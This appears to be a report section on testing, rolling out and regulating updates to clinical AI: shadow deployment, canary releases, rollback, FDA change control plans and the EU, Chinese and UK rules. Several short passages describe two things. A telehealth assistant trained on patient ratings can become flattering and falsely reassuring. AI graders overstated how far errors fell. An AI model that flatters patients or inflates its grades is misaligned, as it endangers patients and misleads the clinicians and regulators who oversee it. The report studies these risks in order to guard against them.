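Two versions can be equally accurate overall and still give different answers to the same patient. If both respond correctly to 95% of emergencies, they may fail in the same 5% of cases or in different ones.

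Bilionis and colleagues measured how retraining affected their model, which predicts dangerously high blood sugar in young people. They divided each of four datasets into six periods and retrained the model as each period ended. Retraining on all past data gave an average AUROC of 0.64 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 without retraining. Between one version and the next, 0% to 7% of predictions switched between high and low risk.

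The team also tested how much each prediction depended on chance by repeatedly resampling the training data, retraining the model and checking how often the resulting models agreed about the same patient. On average, 31.9% of patients had a period of low agreement, but a breakdown by patient group gives only 9% to 17%, so the exact share is uncertain. In a separate comparison, models with nearly the same accuracy disagreed on about 20% to 32% of predictions, so the choice of model affected the advice for many patients.

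Unstable predictions were somewhat more common in some groups. Predictions flipped often for 5.4% of patients from lower-income households, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income households, and for 4.2% of older children, compared with 1.3% of younger children. With 496 patients in total, these percentages represent few people.

Updating also changed how well the model served different groups. Without updates, the share of high-risk weeks it caught differed by 25 percentage points between children whose caregivers had more and less education. Retraining on all past data reduced the gap to 17 points, and retraining on only the latest batch reduced it to 20. Between boys and girls, retraining on only the latest batch produced the smallest gap of any method, at 13 points. The averages reported by Bilionis and colleagues therefore don't fully support their conclusion that using only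 the latest batch consistently widens gaps between groups.

An AUROC of 0.65 is low, and a stronger model would probably change fewer answers. Still, the study is a good reason to report changed answers as well as average accuracy. The telehealth company can list every test case in which the advice changed and have clinicians read those first. A language model's replies vary at random, so the company should run each case several times with each version to avoid mistaking ordinary variation for an effect of the update.

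### Review by clinicians

Clinicians should grade a sample of full replies from both versions, in random order and without seeing ratings or version names. The fixed cases mainly test whether the assistant recommends the right action, while a clinician can also notice when a correct recommendation is hard to find among reassurances. Clinicians may still recognize the new version if its tone is much warmer.

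AI graders can read far more replies than human reviewers, but they may exaggerate an improvement. After the first audit, Penda redesigned its tool and gave the new version to about half of its clinicians in a study with OpenAI that covered 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. GPT-4.1's grades of the same kind of records showed larger reductions, of 19% for diagnostic errors and 22% for treatment errors.

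### Shadow deployment

During shadow deployment, patients still see only the old version's replies. Hospitals already test new tools this way. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation in which radiologists could not see the AI's output. The team reviewed the output afterwards and used the findings to choose settings and prepare the safety documents. For a risk model such as the sepsis alarm, *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends measuring the model's accuracy in each patient group and the number of alerts it would send.

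Live data can reveal faults that prepared tests miss. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which tested updates to robot software, shadow deployment found 40% of the detected faults and isolated tests found the rest. The proportions may be very different in healthcare, where practice varies widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for such trials, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports huge differences in how researchers conduct them.

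Clinicians do not have to read every shadow reply. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the fact that two models can differ in accuracy only where they give different answers. If the old and new assistants recommend different actions in 0.5% of conversations, their error rates cannot differ by more than 0.5 percentage points, whatever the right answers are. In replayed data from 785 pairs of models, 56% of harmless updates passed without anyone labelling a case. Where labels were necessary, the method used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when cases were chosen at random.

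The method works when the assistant chooses between rest, an appointment and an emergency department, but Balachandran's guarantees do not cover judgements of open-ended text. A low rate of disagreement, like a low average KL, can hide a dangerous change in how the assistant treats the few patients with worrying symptoms. Clinicians should therefore read every conversation in which the new version recommends less urgent care than the old one.

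Shadow deployment suits the sepsis model better than the telehealth assistant. The sepsis model can calculate a score from the same data whether or not anyone sees the score. In a chat, the patient replies to the old version's question. If the new version would have asked something else, nobody knows what she would have said, so the test covers only single replies, not whole conversations.

### A small release with stopping rules

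A small random group of patients should receive the new version first. Software engineers call this a *canary release*. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a change to 5–10% of users for 24 to 48 hours and reversing it immediately if the measures get worse. This period is long enough to find broken software but too short to reliably detect rare harm. With 5% of traffic, the new version of the telehealth assistant would hold 1,000 conversations in two days. If it harmed 1 patient in 1,000, there would be a 37% chance that no harm had occurred by then. User satisfaction, one of the measures the paper suggests, is also a weak check here, as the GPT-4o update showed.

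Two weeks would give 7,000 conversations, about 70 of them emergencies. At the usual failure rate of 5%, the company should expect three or four missed emergencies. It could decide in advance to withdraw the update at the eighth miss. If the failure rate has not changed, the chance of a false alarm is about 2%. Staff can check the count every day without raising that chance, because it already covers the full two weeks. Repeating an ordinary significance test every day would produce many more false alarms.

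This rule would detect a fall in correct escalation from 95% to 85% about 84% of the time, but a fall to 90% only 40% of the time. It has almost no power to detect a one-point loss, so the large test set has to come first. The company should also stop the release while clinicians investigate any death or serious injury they attribute to the new version's advice.

Patients in the small group need extra protection. The company can run the old version silently alongside the new one and have a clinician phone any patient the old version would have sent to a doctor but the new one did not. Each patient should also stay with one version, so that the advice does not change between chats about the same illness.

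Clear stopping rules are uncommon. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, found that practical standards for when to act and what to do remain incomplete. After full release, the company can keep monitoring the update with control charts, which add up small deviations and raise an alarm when the total passes a limit. Feng and colleagues recommend them in their 2022 review of quality improvement for clinical AI.

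### Rollback

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) advises restoring the whole configuration, because a model may depend on particular data processing or search indexes. For the telehealth assistant, this includes the prompt, the safety filter and the format of stored notes. Restoring only the old model would pair it with a new prompt, a combination nobody has tested. If another company supplies the underlying language model, the contract should require it to keep the old version available long enough for a rollback.

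Restoring the earlier version of the software does not undo advice the faulty version has already given, so the company has to find and contact patients whom the faulty version may have wrongly reassured. It should also mark the conversations and notes from that period so that they do not enter the next training set as examples of good care. A rehearsal before release would show whether staff can do this quickly.

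### Whether testing delays useful fixes

The main objection to such a procedure is that patients are harmed while a good update waits. If the current assistant has a fault that harms ten patients a day and the repair spends 30 days in testing, the delay harms 300 people. In Feng, Emerson and Simon's simulations, testing also lowered average sensitivity when every proposed model was a large improvement. The average over the period was 79.0% with no testing, 77.1% when the rule compared each model with the last, and 75.3% when it compared each model with every approved version. All three reached about 80% by the end. But when the quality of proposals rose and fell, final sensitivity was 71.1% if every model was approved and 79.9% under the strict rule.

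The best answer is to match the tests to the harm a change could do. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) takes this approach, and recommends shadow deployment for high-risk uses where a full randomised trial is impractical. Within what regulators allow, the telehealth company could use three levels:

| Change | Tests before full release |
|---|---|
| New button or page layout | Software tests and a short trial with users |
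| Urgent rule that sends more patients to a doctor | Full automated test set and a quick review by clinicians, then close monitoring |
| Training on ratings, or a new underlying model | All five steps |

The second level would deal with most of the 300 cases in the example. If the assistant misses pneumonia in patients whose fever returns, the company can add a fixed rule within a day or two and retrain the model later. It can also switch off advice on that symptom and refer everyone who reports it to a clinician.

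The size of an edit is a poor guide to its risk. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* found in experiments that well-meant additions to a prompt improved some behaviours and damaged others. Even a one-sentence change should therefore go through the automated tests, which take hours rather than weeks.

Developers can also make the slower tests cheaper. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) shows how a hospital that has already run a randomised trial of a risk model can reuse the results for patients whom both the old and new versions flag. For the new trial, the hospital then has to recruit only patients whom the new version flags but the old one doesn't.

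Small hospitals would find it harder to collect enough cases. If 2.9% of encounters involve sepsis, as under the research definition in Dutta's study, collecting 1,850 cases would take about 64,000 encounters. Davis and colleagues suggest that organisations with too little data could monitor and update models together. Pooling data gives a better estimate of the average effect but could still miss a fault caused by one hospital's equipment or habits, so each hospital would also need its own shadow deployment.

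## What regulators allow

An update that passes every test may still need a regulator's permission. In most countries, software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment counts as a medical device, and device law developed around products such as pacemakers, which don't change after they leave the factory. A regulator reviews a particular version of the software, so if it later changes, patients may be using a version that the regulator hasn't seen.

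### When a change needs new permission

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most moderate-risk devices through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the maker later changes the product in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, it has to apply again. For smaller changes, it only has to keep records. These rules work well for a locked model, but a company that retrained the sepsis model every three months could need four new clearances a year.

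A *predetermined change control plan* lets the maker get permission in advance for future changes. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. FDA had authorised the first ones in 2020, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### The three parts of a plan

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the three parts a plan should contain. FDA issued the current version in August 2025, with the same three parts. The last column of the table shows what the maker of the hypothetical sepsis model might write.

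| Part | What it covers | Sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned and the performance each should reach | Recalibrate two parameters every quarter; retrain the whole model once a year on the same inputs |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will manage data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks fixed beforehand | Keep records from before the alarm; test at hospitals that supplied no training data; set a non-inferiority margin for each age group |
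| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests control the risks | Treatment may hide the risk of flagged patients, so compare them with patients on wards without alerts |

FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker then doesn't have to apply again to release any change that follows the plan. If it releases a significant change that the plan does not describe, or one that did not reach its pass mark, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and FDA can have it seized. A promise to "improve the model using feedback" would be too vague, because it doesn't specify the changes or the tests.

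The law also offers some protection against creep. A competitor that wants to show its product is equivalent to a device with a plan must compare it with the version that FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. The protection is incomplete, because a changed version can become the standard for comparison once FDA clears it in a later application.

### Whether a plan can cover automatic updates

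The guidance covers changes that people make by hand, changes that software makes automatically (which the FDA calls "continuous learning"), and combinations of the two. StarFish Medical, an engineering firm, lists the same scope for the 2025 version. US rules therefore do not ban online learning, but they require the maker to set out the tests in advance, so the software would have to run those tests itself and reject any version that failed.

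Getting approval for a device that keeps learning after deployment is hard in practice. According to Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian health directorate, the FDA had not approved any device that used continuous learning as of November 2024. Testing updates automatically requires prompt and correct labels. A two-parameter correction checked against an instrument would therefore be the easiest to justify to a regulator, and an assistant that learns from star ratings would be among the hardest.

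### A plan that FDA has authorised

In August 2026, Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) reported that GE HealthCare could now automatically update Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, which outlines organs on scans to help clinicians plan radiotherapy. GE HealthCare (2026) had claimed less in June, describing a framework for introducing future updates.

According to the clearance documents from FDA (2026), dated 27 March, the company contacts its customers and sends them release notes when a new version is ready, and the customers decide whether to install it. This report calls these periodic updates, and the documents do not support the term "self-updating". Yesil Science is right that the company can release updates without a new 510(k) application each time.

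The plan allows five kinds of change:

- new models for CT or MR scans
- new models for a type of scan taken on certain radiotherapy machines
- retraining on better data
- retraining on a model design that FDA has already cleared
- applying existing CT models to scans from those same radiotherapy machines

The company tests a retrained model's outlines of each organ in three ways. The average distance between the software's outline and an expert's must be under 3 mm. The Dice score, which measures how much the two outlines overlap, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match), must reach a pass mark that depends on the software's published past performance. On both measures, the new model must also be non-inferior to the most recent release. Finally, users rate the outlines from 1 to 5, and the average must be at least 3.

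An organ's outline needs to pass only two of the three tests. In the evaluation for the March clearance, which applied a similar rule, users gave the outline of the optic chiasm (where the optic nerves cross) an average rating of 2.6, but it qualified because it passed the other two tests. This is a sensible use of ratings, because ratings alone could not override how well an outline matched the experts'.

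Comparing each version only with the last one allows small declines to add up. The fixed pass marks limit this, although an organ that passes the user test can fail one of the two measurements. The company must also check results by age, sex, scanner and institution.

Organ-outlining software suits this kind of plan because experts can draw the correct outlines before the test, and a trained professional reviews the software's outlines and edits them where necessary. But when the telehealth assistant tells a patient to rest at home, nobody reviews the advice before she follows it.

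### The discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as language models. FDA says on the paper's web page that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to do what the paper discusses. Rules could be a long way off, since FDA published its first discussion paper on changes to AI devices in April 2019 and took more than five years to issue final guidance on change control plans.

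The paper places each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, gives some of FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high-risk, even though the software only gives advice. Prescribing antibiotics without a clinician for confirmed strep throat is riskier on the first axis but less risky on the second.

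The telehealth assistant would rank high because it tells patients what to do and a wrong answer could be fatal. Adding "talk to your doctor" to its replies would not lower its rank. FDA would also consider whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can end with firm advice.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is considering whether functions for patients are riskier than those for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an output. The experiment by Shekar and colleagues, in which lay people accepted most of the inaccurate answers, supports that concern.

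Before release, FDA might require tests in up to ten areas, followed by clinical confirmation, which could be shadow deployment or a full clinical study. The tests would apply to the finished product, not just the language model inside it. One area is recognizing emergencies, where testers would check whether the device reassures patients too much. Training on patient ratings can cause this fault.

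### More monitoring in exchange for less certainty

The FDA describes three ways to check a device after release. The maker could periodically repeat the original tests, independent clinicians could review a sample of real conversations, and software could monitor for drift. Repeating the tests can reveal that the software has changed, but a locked model would keep getting similar scores even if its patients had changed completely. Reviewing recent conversations could reveal a change in the patients.

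The most contentious question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release if the maker promises more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly favours this. It rightly argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, and that monitoring finds failures nobody could have predicted. It also argues that pre-release studies can bankrupt a small company. But Innolitics's clients would save money under the change, and patients would bear more of the risk until monitoring found a fault.

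How much more depends on the monitoring. Suppose the telehealth assistant handles 100 emergencies among its 10,000 daily conversations. If it passes 3,000 emergency test cases without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.1%, or fewer than about one missed emergency every ten days. If FDA accepted 300 cases instead, the rate could be 1%, or one missed emergency a day. At that rate, clinicians who reviewed 100 random conversations a day would have a 1% chance of seeing that day's failure. They would take 100 days on average to find the first failure, and by then about 100 patients would have received dangerous advice.

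The trade would be much safer if clinicians concentrated on conversations that mentioned worrying symptoms, and if the company followed up with patients the assistant had told to stay at home. The FDA would have to require such checks before release, because a general promise to monitor would not replace the missing evidence.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that FDA will accept data collected after release in place of some of the evidence it requires before release. Its guidance for other devices already allows this for some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience FDA's device centre has been reluctant to use that option. She also thinks the proposed monitoring may require new legal powers.

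### When a supplier changes the model

Many devices will depend on a language model from another company, which may update it without asking the device's maker. FDA asks how makers should detect and respond to such changes. Possible responses range from recording the change in the maker's own files to getting FDA's authorisation first, and a change control plan could cover some cases in between. Covington notes that the maker would remain responsible for evaluating the finished product.

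Innolitics suggests repeating a fixed set of tests every night to catch an unannounced change. This is cheap and would reveal a large change within a day, but it would probably miss a small one, which takes far more test cases to detect. A contract that fixes the version and requires notice of any change is better protection, if the supplier agrees to it.

FDA also proposes a voluntary confidential file in which a supplier could describe its model's training data, known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and FDA acknowledges that suppliers have limited incentive to disclose this information.

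### Comments on the paper

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in its article *GenAI* that more than 500 comments arrived. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, according to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples so that different reviewers would classify the same device the same way. It worries that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of reducing risk. It also prefers tests of specific tasks to claims about a device's general "competency".

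The Chamber opposes treating devices as riskier simply because patients use them. It argues that risk depends on whether adequate safeguards, such as review by a qualified person, come between the output and the clinical decision. This distinction is reasonable, but it would not help the telehealth assistant, because patients act on its advice directly.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. This is convincing for faults in the model itself, since a clinic can't inspect billions of parameters. It is less convincing for faults that begin locally, such as the ageing light boxes that distorted eye tests, because the hospital may be the only one able to notice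 them.

In a round of comments before the paper, the device industry group AdvaMed said that FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted FDA to update its pathways for generative AI (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

### The European Union, China and the United Kingdom

Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loop. AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale, as most diagnostic software does.

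Label contamination fits this wording better than masking by treatment does, because masking begins with a correct alarm and may involve no biased output. It is also unclear whether a model that its maker retrains offline once a year "continues to learn" in the sense of Article 15. If it does not, the rule would miss some of the worst loops in the simulations by Adam and colleagues, which came from training only on recent records.

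The Act also has a counterpart to the US plan. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as a substantial modification, and so do not require a new assessment, if the maker specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its requirements apply in stages. Under the original text, the requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices would apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. On either timetable, Article 15 did not yet bind the makers of these devices in December 2026.

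China's regulator has the simplest rule, which requires makers to lock a medical algorithm while it is in use. This excludes online learning, even for small, bounded corrections, where the case for it is strongest. Makers can still train a new version offline and seek permission for it. The rule prevents a model from changing unnoticed, but it does not protect the next version from label contamination.

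The UK is closer to the US approach. Its medicines regulator joined FDA and Health Canada in issuing five guiding principles for change control plans, according to the insurer Medmarc's *FDA Guidance on AI Medical Devices*. Such principles are not law, so they do not by themselves let a maker change a device without a new assessment.

### What falls outside the rules

All these device rules depend on what a product is for. In the US, software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. FDA does not usually regulate AI for scheduling, billing or general wellness information (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). Some software that supports health professionals is also excluded, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A patient-facing assistant could not rely on that exclusion.

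Consumer chatbots are the largest gap in oversight. Many millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health every week, but MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics reports that FDA cleared a product from UpDoc in December 2025 in which a language model handles the conversation and fixed rules determine the care. Both can be true, since a company may have clearance for a product it is not yet selling. Either way, FDA's oversight currently reaches very few of the conversations in which people get medical advice from a language model.

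Covington points out that the discussion paper gives no criteria for deciding which generative AI functions are devices, and does not connect the two axes to the existing risk classes. Two assistants could therefore give the same advice about a cough, but only the one whose maker describes it as a medical product would have to pass FDA's tests.

AI scribes may also fall outside device regulation. Their mistakes can still harm regulated products, because an invented diagnosis in a visit note can become a training label for a risk model. The maker of that model would have to look for such errors itself.

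### Patient ratings as training data

None of the rules described here mentions patient ratings as training data. The closest is a request for comments that FDA published in September 2025 on how AI devices perform in real use. In Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a law firm suggests that companies could respond by explaining how they use feedback in model updates, but the feedback it refers to comes from clinicians rather than patients.

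Existing rules could still apply to ratings indirectly. A US change control plan must describe how the maker manages its data and retrains the model, so FDA could ask the telehealth company how it corrects for unanswered surveys, who checks five-star replies for safety, and which tests would block a more flattering version of the model. Article 15 could apply when an assistant gives false reassurance, receives five stars for it and then learns from the rating, provided the assistant counts as a system that continues to learn.

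These rules are harder to apply when a maker uses ratings to choose between prompts, because the model's parameters never change. FDA's discussion paper recognises that changes to prompts can alter how a device behaves, but it does not require makers to test those changes. If the assistant is not a device, its maker can train it on raw star ratings without showing any device regulator how it chose those ratings.
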